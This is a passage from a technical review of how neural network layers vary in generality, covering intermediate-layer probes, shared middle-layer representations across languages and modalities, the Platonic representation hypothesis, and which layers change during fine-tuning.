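They first added the features of one intermediate layer to those of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. When they chose the best intermediate layer for each task, accuracy rose by 3.5 per cent on average. Doubling the number of features might have helped regardless of which features they added, so they also tried adding the second-to-last layer of another ResNet-50. This raised accuracy by 1 per cent less than the intermediate layer did, although it required running a second network. The extra features evidently help partly because there are more of them, but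 features from an intermediate layer of the same network help more.

The full method has four steps:

1. Collect features from every layer, averaging over regions of the image to reduce their number, and bring each layer's features to the same overall scale. This can still leave more than a million features.
2. Train a linear classifier on all of them, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.
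3. Give each feature $i$ the score $s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$, where $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $j$, and keep only the features with the highest scores.
4. Train a new linear classifier on those features.

The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Task | Last layer only | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming cat and dog breeds | 87.4 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
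| Reading house numbers | 47.5 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 59.3 |
| Counting objects | 39.7 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Locating a shape | 40.4 | 64.9 | 94.8 | 87.9 |
| Average of 19 tasks | 57.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 42.1 |

The other layers added almost nothing to accuracy on pets, which ImageNet covers well, but they added 37 points on house numbers. For house numbers, then, earlier layers held information that a linear classifier could not get from the last layer. Evci and colleagues measured how close a task is to ImageNet by taking the accuracy of the last-layer probe and subtracting that of a network trained from scratch. The difference is 74 points for pets and −48 for locating a shape. The further a task was from ImageNet by this measure, the more an extra layer helped.

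An ImageNet classifier needs little information about an object's position, because the label is the same wherever the object appears. That explains why the last layer did poorly at locating shapes. But Head2Toe also scored 30 points below fine-tuning on this task. It averages features over regions, which blurs positions, so it may have discarded some of the information in the early layers.

On average, Head2Toe matched or slightly beat fine-tuning without changing any of the network's weights. Evci and colleagues offer a reason. If fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, the new output is approximately

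$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \approx F_{\text{old}}(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for the input $x$, and the sum runs over the whole network. Fine-tuning would then mostly make existing features available to the output, not create new ones. The coefficients $c_i$ vary with the input, however, whereas a linear classifier has to use the same weights for every image. The approximation also fails if the weights change a lot, which may be the case for locating shapes.

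The selected features differed greatly from task to task. Choosing features one by one worked better than choosing whole layers, so the same layer contains both useful and useless features for a given task. When Evci and colleagues used the features selected for one task on another, accuracy usually fell, although it sometimes rose on the flowers and pets tasks. No task's selection was best for all the others. If the network contained one set of universal features, in early or late layers, this experiment should have come close to finding it.

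In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) used a probe for vision transformers that weights the layers by attention, separately for each image, and then classifies the combined representation. It did better than ordinary last-layer probes across 20 datasets, and relied most on intermediate layers when a task differed from the pretraining data. This agrees with what Evci and colleagues had found by a different method.

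*Vertical Fusion* (2026) argues that the only way to gain much from a vision transformer is to combine its layers, because they are so similar that useful features are spread across all of them and no single layer can stand out. Uselis and Oh's small gains from vision transformers fit this argument. The result on the doodles does not fit, since a single well-chosen point inside DINOv2 beat the last layer's stream by 8.4 points.

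## Models trained on several languages or on images and text

Yosinski and colleagues expected the first layers of image networks to be general because every photograph contains edges. A model trained on both French and Chinese has no such shared feature in its input. "Fleur" and "花" both mean flower, but they are different tokens, and the first vectors the model looks up for them need not be similar. A photograph of a flower has even less in common with either word.

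In such a model, the early layers may be specific to one kind of input, and representations shared across languages may appear only after those layers have converted the input into something like its meaning. The last layers may also be specific to a language, because a model that answers in Chinese has to output Chinese tokens. Representations would then go from specific to shared and back to specific, whereas in the general-to-specific pattern they start out general. The early layers would still not be specific to a task. A layer that assembles French words from their pieces can help with any task on French text but is of little use for Chinese.

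### Three ways to combine images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two separate networks, an encoder for images and an encoder for text. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and computes one vector $u_i$ for each image and one vector $v_i$ for each caption, all scaled to the same length. It then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/T}},$$

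plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. This contrastive loss is small when each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to any other in the batch. Only the two outputs have to agree, so one would expect sharing at the end of each encoder and little of it before.

LLaVA connects an image encoder to an existing language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes alongside the vectors for words. The image has already passed through a whole vision transformer, so the language model's first layer comes late in the processing of an image but early in the processing of text. The model learns only to predict text, and its training does not directly reward similar vectors for an image and its caption. If images and text share representations anyway, they most likely do so in the language model's middle layers,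 which represent the meaning of text.

Meta's Chameleon is a single transformer trained from the start on text and on images converted to tokens. Images and text pass through the same weights, but their representations could still be separate, because the residual stream has thousands of directions and the two could use different ones. Chameleon should behave like a multilingual model, with images and text sharing representations most in the middle layers.

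### Middle layers that languages share

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for the shared stage in Llama 2, a family of language models whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream after an earlier block. This gives a probability for every possible next token, as if the model ended at that block.

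In one task, they gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word to translate. At each layer they recorded the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent, although the prompt contained no English. They chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so they could read both probabilities directly. The largest Llama 2 model, with 80 layers, went through three phases.

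| Layers | Entropy of the next-token prediction | Language with the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits, so the lens showed almost no preference for any word in the first half of the layers. Those layers may still be processing the text, because the lens detects only what already points towards an output token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the early layers join pieces of words together and combine words into larger units.

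Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned mostly from English. They reject the simpler explanation of the English phase, that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They measured how far the vectors in each layer point towards output tokens of any language, on a scale where the tokens themselves average 100 per cent. The figure stayed around 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30, so the lens does not show most of what the middle layers represent.

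The language that a model's middle layers most resemble may depend on its training text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* by comparing models trained on different mixtures of languages. When Llama 2 and Llama 3, which learned mainly from English, processed Chinese text, their middle-layer representations were closer to English tokens. In Baichuan 2, which learned mainly from Chinese, they were closer to Chinese tokens even when the input was English. BLOOM's training text was more balanced, and its middle layers were not clearly closer to any one language. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

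BLOOM's middle layers were still shared between languages. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models, including BLOOM, and measured how similar each sentence's vector was to its translation's. They then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other, since all vectors in a layer may be somewhat alike. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers of all four models. A model therefore doesn't need a dominant language to have shared middle layers, though a dominant language does shift the representations in those layers toward itself.

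### The same comparison in a larger model

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They used between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of sentences from translated novels, each pairing English with one of six other European languages. They measured information imbalance, which Mahaut and Baroni also used for vision models. Here it is 0 when sentences that are neighbours in English have neighbouring translations, and 1 when the neighbours are unrelated.

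For every pair of languages, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers, higher at the last layer and highest at the first. Shuffling the translations raised it to 1 at every layer, so the agreement came from the meaning of the sentences rather than from a general similarity between the representations.

Acevedo and colleagues also compared the two directions of the measure to check for a lean towards English. English and Italian predicted each other equally well in the middle of the network, but English was the better predictor about a fifth of the way through and again in the last quarter. The equal scores in the middle are hard to reconcile with a middle stage that is simply English. However, they show only that neither language's neighbours contain more information than the other's. The common representation could still lie closer to English words, as the logit lens suggests.

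Languages also shared the middle layers to different degrees. Hungarian, which has the least online text of the six and is the only one outside the Indo-European family, had a similar curve but worse scores throughout. Across a larger set of languages, those with more online text agreed better with English. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, but it suggests that a "universal" middle layer may serve some languages much better than others.

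Another comparison shows that the reversal depends on the input. When Acevedo and colleagues ran the same English text through DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the models' first layers predicted each other well, presumably because they had learned similar vectors for the same words. Agreement dipped about a tenth of the way through the layers, then was highest from there to roughly the halfway point. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama's neighbours far better than Llama predicted DeepSeek's. Separately trained models therefore have similar early layers when given the same words, even though a single model's early layers differ when it is given the same meaning in two languages.

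### Changing the language or the concept

Similar vectors might be a by-product that the model never uses. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this by copying vectors from one run of a model into another, as Huang and Chang did with image patches. In the first run, the 32-layer Llama 2 7B had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. In the second, it had to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues took the vector at the end of the first prompt, inserted it at the same layer and position in the second, and let the model finish.

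| Layer of the copied vector | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

From about layer 12, the copied vector determined the language of the answer but not the word. From about layer 16, it determined both. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least in this task. Dumas and colleagues cite a study by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order isn't a fixed feature of the layers.

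This result leaves two possibilities. The model could store a concept separately from its language, or it could have a different "book" for each language and convert between them. To decide, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages. If each vector is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

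$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept but mixes the language information. If concept and language can't be separated, the model should be unable to translate the average.

When they replaced the vector for the French word for "lemon" with the average, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when they used a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair did not raise the probability. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23, which was trained specifically for many languages. Llama 2 could also define a concept from its averaged vector.

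These are strong results for simple nouns, but the researchers did not test words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The averaging experiment is also less informative about early layers, because the researchers replaced the word's vector at the chosen layer and every later one. The experiment succeeded when they started at any layer up to 15, so replacing the vectors from layer 15 onwards was enough, and the earlier vectors may or may not have been shared.

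Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama 3's middle-layer vector for the English word "Bad" from that for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. This made the continuations more positive about as effectively as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency. The same method worked in arithmetic, where adding the difference between two English number words could make the model continue "4=1+" with "2+1" instead of "3", which keeps the sum correct. When the intervention was strong enough, the model did so in more than 90 per cent of cases.

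Anthropic traced individual features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

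*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models with different amounts of English in their training text. A cross-layer transcoder imitates part of a model's computation with a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and lets a feature contribute to several later layers. The middle layers formed a space shared across languages whatever the proportion of English. The study also found reasons why models do worse in languages other than English. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, split words in these languages into more pieces, so early layers have to specialise in reassembling them. The shared clusters in the middle layers are also weaker for these languages, as are the late features that turn concepts back into words.

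### Images and sounds in a language model

Wu and colleagues call the shared middle layers a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the brain combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. They tested whether images also reach the hub by running 1,000 captioned photographs through LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, an image's vector was more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. Chameleon provides stronger evidence because LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which was already trained to match images with text.

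They also showed LLaVA images of a single colour and applied the logit lens to each patch. In the middle layers, the colour's name was the nearest token in the vocabulary in up to about 20 per cent of cases, which is far above chance. Recordings of sounds such as a quacking duck gave a comparable result in SALMONN, a model for audio and text. In its middle layers, matching sounds and labels were closer together than mismatched ones.

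Chameleon also used this common representation. Wu and colleagues gave it images with two colours, replaced the vectors for one colour with the output vector of a different colour word, and asked about the colours. The model's answers changed accordingly. The researchers left the second colour unchanged to rule out the possibility that inserting a word made the model more likely to say it whatever the question.

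Acevedo and colleagues asked whether images and text are represented similarly even in separate networks that were never trained together. They compared a vision model's representations of photographs with DeepSeek-V3's representations of the captions, using five captions per photograph. They took DeepSeek-V3's representations from a fixed point, about 60 per cent of the way through the network, and compared them with those from different layers of the vision model.

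| Vision model | Best layer | Imbalance from text to image | Imbalance from image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | last | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image GPT | about 40% depth | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The layers that best matched the captions also best grouped photographs of the same kind of object. This was the last layer in DINOv2 but a layer near the middle in image GPT, as in the single-modality studies. Image GPT's last layers are specific to pixels, much as Llama 2's are specific to the language of the answer.

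CLIP's two encoders matched each other less closely than DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 did, with an imbalance of about 0.25, even though CLIP was trained to match images with captions and the other two models were trained separately. CLIP's text encoder is thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, but size can't be the whole explanation, because image GPT was the largest of the vision models and matched text worst. Part of the gap arose because some captions were too long for CLIP. On captions that fitted, the imbalance was 0.18 for CLIP and 0.11 for the other pair. Another possible cause is that CLIP's training matches a single summary vector for each image and text, while Acevedo and colleagues averaged over all tokens.

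CLIP's scores also varied less with depth than those of the separately trained pairs. Its loss acts only on the outputs of the image and text encoders, but it seems to make the representations in their earlier layers more similar too.

### General features before the end of a contrastive encoder

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger CLIP-type model on 5.4 billion images with text, then on 22 million videos, and tested its layers on very different tasks. The largest version has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. Its final output was excellent at the tasks that contrastive training prepares a model for, such as sorting photographs into named classes, but other layers were better at spatial tasks. The table gives results for frozen features, and also the last layer's score after further training that Bolya and colleagues call spatial alignment.

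| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 50 | Layer 50 after spatial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in videos | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 61.5 |
| Estimating distance (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.275 |
| Assigning every pixel to a class | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 48.9 |

Bolya and colleagues found a reason for the peak in tracking performance. Up to layer 32, each patch attended mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33, every patch also attended to a few background patches, which the network apparently uses to store information about the whole image. Their tracking method compares patches directly, so its performance drops immediately. Tasks that depend more on recognising objects benefit from the information about the whole image, and performance on them peaks in later layers.

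For language tasks, they connected the encoder to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then trained the encoder and the connection while keeping the language model fixed. They tried three different layers as the connection point. Captioning scores can exceed 100 because they are not percentages.

| Layer connected | Reading text, charts and diagrams | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about videos |
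|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Layer 47 was best on average, mainly because the last three layers were much worse for reading text. Captioning was the only task that worked best from the last layer, which makes sense because the model learned by matching images with captions. The closer a task was to the training objective, the less its accuracy fell towards the last layer.

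In a 24-layer version, a series of changes to the training recipe, including more varied cropping and a gradual increase in image resolution, raised the best layer's object detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving early on. Larger models showed the same pattern. Researchers who judged contrastive models by their output could therefore conclude that extra size didn't help with spatial tasks, even though the models' internal features were improving.

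To make the inner features available at the output, Bolya and colleagues developed two methods:

- In language alignment, they removed the last three layers, connected layer 47 to Llama 3 and trained the encoder and the language model together to predict text about 70 million images, documents and videos. They then detached the encoder.
- In spatial alignment, they trained the last layer to reproduce the original network's features at layer 41, while hiding three quarters of the patches. At the same time, the similarities between patches had to match those from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects.

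After language alignment, the new last layer was the best one for every type of language task. With a larger Llama model, the score for reading text, charts and diagrams rose from 60.8 using the original encoder's best inner layer to 72.4 using the aligned encoder. The training must therefore have improved the features as well as moved them to the last layer. The most convincing evidence that it also moved existing features is that the score for grounding, which means finding the object that a phrase describes, rose from 66.6 to 71.3 without any grounding examples in the alignment data.

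Spatial alignment needed both teachers, layer 41 and SAM. Copying layer 41 alone gave good results on recognition and measurement but poor results on tracking, while using SAM alone improved tracking and worsened the rest. Even with both teachers, layer 39 of the original model gave better distance estimates than any layer of the aligned model. The two alignment methods also produced separate encoders, so no single last layer was best for every task.

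### Do all good models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and good models of either would recover the reality that produces them.

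The hypothesis conflicts with the claim that deep layers are task-specific. If it holds, the late layers of an image classifier and of a language model should become more alike as both models improve. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarise the reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting this. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a model with many tasks. Larger models are better able to find a representation that works for all of them, and networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

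Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbours. For each of $N$ inputs, let $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that model A represents as most similar to input $i$, and $\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

A photograph scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest photographs have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. More capable models had higher scores.

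Some critics accept that representations align but doubt the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to the "reality" in the hypothesis, because that reality is a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone can't distinguish what a model represents from what merely correlates with it, and recommends looking at how a model uses its representations in a task. The experiments by Dumas and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues examine this use within single models.

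Acevedo and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly treated a model as if it had one representation, which leaves open which layers converge. In their results, the layers of image GPT that agreed best with text were near the middle, so this kind of convergence is compatible with late layers remaining specific to their objective.

The most serious challenge is that larger models can score as more alike without being so. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. The first is width, since wider models would seem to converge even if they had learned nothing. Suppose two layers each produce 1,000 random numbers for each of 1,000 inputs. The layers have nothing in common, but their CKA is about 0.5 because the formula counts each input's match with itself in both layers. The score is about 0.09 with 100 random numbers per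 layer and about 0.8 with 4,000.

The second is depth. If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by comparing each score with the score unrelated representations would produce. Most of the evidence for global convergence, in which the whole arrangement of inputs becomes alike, disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained significant. They call the weaker claim that representations converge on these neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, since two identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours. The findings of Acevedo and colleagues should survive the same correction,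 because information imbalance depends only on neighbours and their shuffled translations scored 1, as unrelated data should.

The same problem affects research comparing language models with the brain. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, several studies found that larger language models predict human brain activity better, but when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed.

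The match between two models' neighbours is itself fairly loose. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested whether models that share relations between items also share the distances. Larger vision models generally aligned better under a generous tolerance, but a strict one left only about 5 per cent of the alignment, both among close neighbours and in the overall structure. Two models can therefore both place a lynx closer to a leopard than to a teapot, but at different distances from the leopard.

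## Where networks change when they are fine-tuned for a new task

The general-to-specific pattern is the usual reason for freezing a network's early layers, but we can also use it to predict what happens when the whole network is fine-tuned. If the early layers already suit the new task, fine-tuning should leave them nearly the same and mainly change the late ones. If the network forgets its first task, restoring the late layers' original weights should recover most of its performance on that task.

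However, late layers could change most for reasons other than being task-specific. The error signal starts at the output and can weaken as it passes back through the network, so early layers may change little whether or not they suit the new task. Changes to the representations also accumulate with depth. If fine-tuning alters the weights of all twelve layers in a network equally, the representation at layer 2 reflects two altered layers and the one at layer 12 reflects twelve. Measuring where a network changes is therefore weaker evidence than freezing or restoring some layers and measuring the effect on accuracy.

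### BERT on three tasks

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the words in a passage that answer a question (SQuAD), and identifying which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically (dependency parsing). The researchers then ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and selected 5,000 tokens. At each layer, they computed how similar the vectors of every pair of tokens were in each model, and correlated the original model's similarities with the fine-tuned model's. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning left the arrangement of the tokens unchanged.

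The layers nearest the input changed very little on any task. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer still had a similarity score of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to differ at layer 4 or 5.

Freezing layers ranked the tasks in the same order. On MNLI, performance held up until the frozen part reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly when three or fewer layers were free to change, and on parsing it dropped even with more layers free. Early layers could stay frozen with little loss in performance, as the pattern predicts, but how many depended on the task.

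Fine-tuning for parsing changes BERT more than one might expect, given how much grammar BERT already encodes beforehand. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree of grammatical links takes many layers. The parsing model was also trained for 20 passes through its data, rather than the usual few for BERT. The longer training may explain some of the change, but it doesn't explain the freezing result.

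Fine-tuning can also change only a few layers because the task is easy. When Merchant and colleagues cut BERT down to its first three layers and fine-tuned those, it did about as well on MNLI as the full model. On SQuAD, it needed five layers to do so. Fine-tuning on MNLI may have left most of BERT unchanged because the task requires little processing, which would make the result weaker evidence about how general those layers are.

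*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) also describes the changes as modest. Across five language tasks, fine-tuning moved the representations of examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved their original arrangement.

### Forgetting the first task

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the layers that make a network forget an earlier task. They trained three convolutional architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five of CIFAR-10's classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task.

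CKA scores comparing each layer before and after training on the second task stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. To test whether these changes mattered, Ramasesh and colleagues restored some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Restoring the highest layers recovered much of the accuracy lost on the first task, while restoring the same number of the lowest layers recovered much less. Freezing the lowest layers during training on the second task hardly affected accuracy on that task.

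After learning the second task, the network still had the information needed for the first. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of the network's layers and compared its accuracy with that of the same classifier on an untrained network. The table gives accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
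| After learning task 2 | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Linear classifier on the layers, after task 2 | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

For ResNet and VGG, the classifier came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. Compared with a classifier trained before the second task, it gave less weight to the final layers and more to earlier ones.

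These results fit the pattern well, but both tasks used small photographs from the same collection, so a first layer suited to one would suit the other with little change. In a second experiment, the classes stayed the same but the kinds of object within them changed, for example from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons. The higher layers again changed most, though the edges and colours in the images would again have differed little. Forgetting also does not occur mainly in the late layers of every network, since restoring those layers did not help in the tunnel-swapping experiment with a wider VGG.

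### What pretrained weights contribute

Medical images are a harder test. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, while a doctor examining the back of an eye looks for tiny red dots. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to find diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the back of the eye, starting from either random or ImageNet-pretrained weights. They measured the probability that a network ranks a patient who needs a specialist above one who does not.

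ResNet-50 scored 96.4 per cent when trained from random weights and 96.7 per cent when trained from pretrained ones. A plain network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8 per cent in both cases. On chest X-rays, pretraining improved results for some diseases and slightly worsened them for others.

Pretraining helped more when there were few images, but much of the benefit did not come from the learned features. Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every filter. The table shows ResNet-50's scores on the eye images.

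| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random, with the pretrained scale | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Pretrained | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. With 100,000, the differences are too small to interpret. The scale also made training faster, so fast training doesn't necessarily mean that a network is reusing old features.

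Raghu and colleagues found some reuse of features in the lowest layers, where the pattern predicts it. When they copied pretrained weights into only the lowest part of the network, the first layer sped up training the most, and further layers added progressively less. Gabor filters generated from a formula worked as well in the first layer as the pretrained weights.

But two of their other observations make early layers look less universal. A small network trained from scratch on the eye images did not seem to learn Gabor filters. When it started with pretrained ones, training erased some of them. Evidently, not every visual task requires the filters that people most often call universal.

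The lowest layers of ResNet-50 also changed little when they started from random weights. The network was large enough to do the task without changing them much, so their small change is not evidence that random filters suited the eye images. An early layer that changes little during fine-tuning may therefore be useful for the new task, or it may just not interfere with it.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, separated features from cruder information in another way. They cut the new task's images into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks, down to single pixels. Shuffling single pixels removes every edge and shape and leaves only the overall mixture of pixel values.

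On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretrained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, so the networks had been reusing visual features. On doodles, the advantage did not shrink. Pretrained networks also learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while networks that started from random weights slowed down sharply as the blocks got smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the images. The scale of the weights, whose effect Raghu and colleagues had isolated a year earlier, could also explain some of it.

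Neyshabur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lower layers hold more general features. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on chest X-rays, CKA similarity to the pretrained network fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last stage. Disturbing the weights of higher layers also reduced accuracy more than disturbing those of lower layers. Both results fit the conclusion, although similarity would also fall with depth if changes merely accumulated from layer to layer.

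### When the early layers need retraining

Retraining only the early layers of a network is sometimes the best way to adapt it, although it should be a poor way if those layers are universal. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They took networks that had learned a task, changed the data, and retrained one block of layers at a time on a small number of labelled examples of the new data. For CIFAR-10, they used networks trained on 50,000 clean images and retrained each block on 1,000 corrupted ones.

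The best block depended on what had changed. The table gives accuracy on the changed data, in per cent.

| What changed | No retraining | All layers retrained | Best part alone | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other damage to images (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first block |
| New subtypes of the same classes, such as other vegetables (Entity-30) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | a middle block |
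| Class labels in reverse order (CIFAR-Flip) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

A CLIP vision transformer gave similar results on two real problems. When the task was to classify medical images from a new hospital with different lighting, retraining only the first, embedding layer gave 95.6 per cent, compared with 92.3 for the whole network and 87.5 for the last three layers. When the task was to identify land use in satellite images from different years and regions, retraining the last three layers did best, with 44.9 per cent, compared with 38.9 for the whole network and 36.0 for the embedding layer.

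The mathematics of a two-layer network shows why. Let the network compute

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx),$$

where $B$ holds the first layer's weights, $v$ the last layer's, and $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. Suppose every image $x$ turns into $Ax$, where $A$ is some reversible distortion such as a change in brightness, and the correct answers stay the same. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ solves the problem completely, because

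$$BA^{-1}(Ax) = Bx.$$

The first layer undoes the distortion, so the last layer can stay as it is. If the first layer stays fixed instead, it may discard information in the distorted image that the answer depends on, and no choice of $v$ can recover that information.

Now suppose the images stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by $t$. Multiplying $v$ by $t$ is enough to adapt the network. Changing only $B$ may fail. For example, if all the weights in $v$ are positive and $t$ is −1, the network would have to output negative numbers, which it cannot do because $\phi$ never produces any.

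Lee and colleagues made the same point with a real network by adding noise to the weights of one block of a ResNet-26. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block worked best, giving 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 for retraining the whole network and 33.7 for retraining only the last layer.

The advantage over full fine-tuning depends on having little new data, as did the benefit of freezing layers in Gerace and colleagues' experiments. With few examples, retraining every layer can overwrite parts of the network that were still correct. The advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues added corrupted images, and when they replaced Adam with AdamW. The user also has to know which block to retrain, and finding it by trying each in turn takes one training run per block. A method that needs less compute sets each layer's learning rate by the size of its error signal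 relative to its weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in that comparison but mostly fell short of retraining the best single block.

These experiments do little to challenge the claim that deep layers are task-specific. The corrupted images belong to the same classes as before, so late layers specific to those classes should still work. The experiments do count against the claim that shallow layers are universal, because the first block had adapted to clean images and stopped working well on damaged ones. Gerace and colleagues had reached a similar result with their artificial versions of CIFAR-10.

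### How a new output layer can spoil good features

Fine-tuning for a new task usually begins by replacing the output layer with one with random weights. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues found that fine-tuning transferred layers improved accuracy, but they tested only on images similar to the training images. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues also tested on images unlike the training images, and found that fine-tuning often did worse on them than training only the new output layer (a linear probe).

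They traced this to the first stage of training, when the output layer is still wrong. Consider a network without nonlinear steps, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ holds the pretrained features and $v$ is the new output layer. For squared error on training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each step of fine-tuning changes $B$ in proportion to

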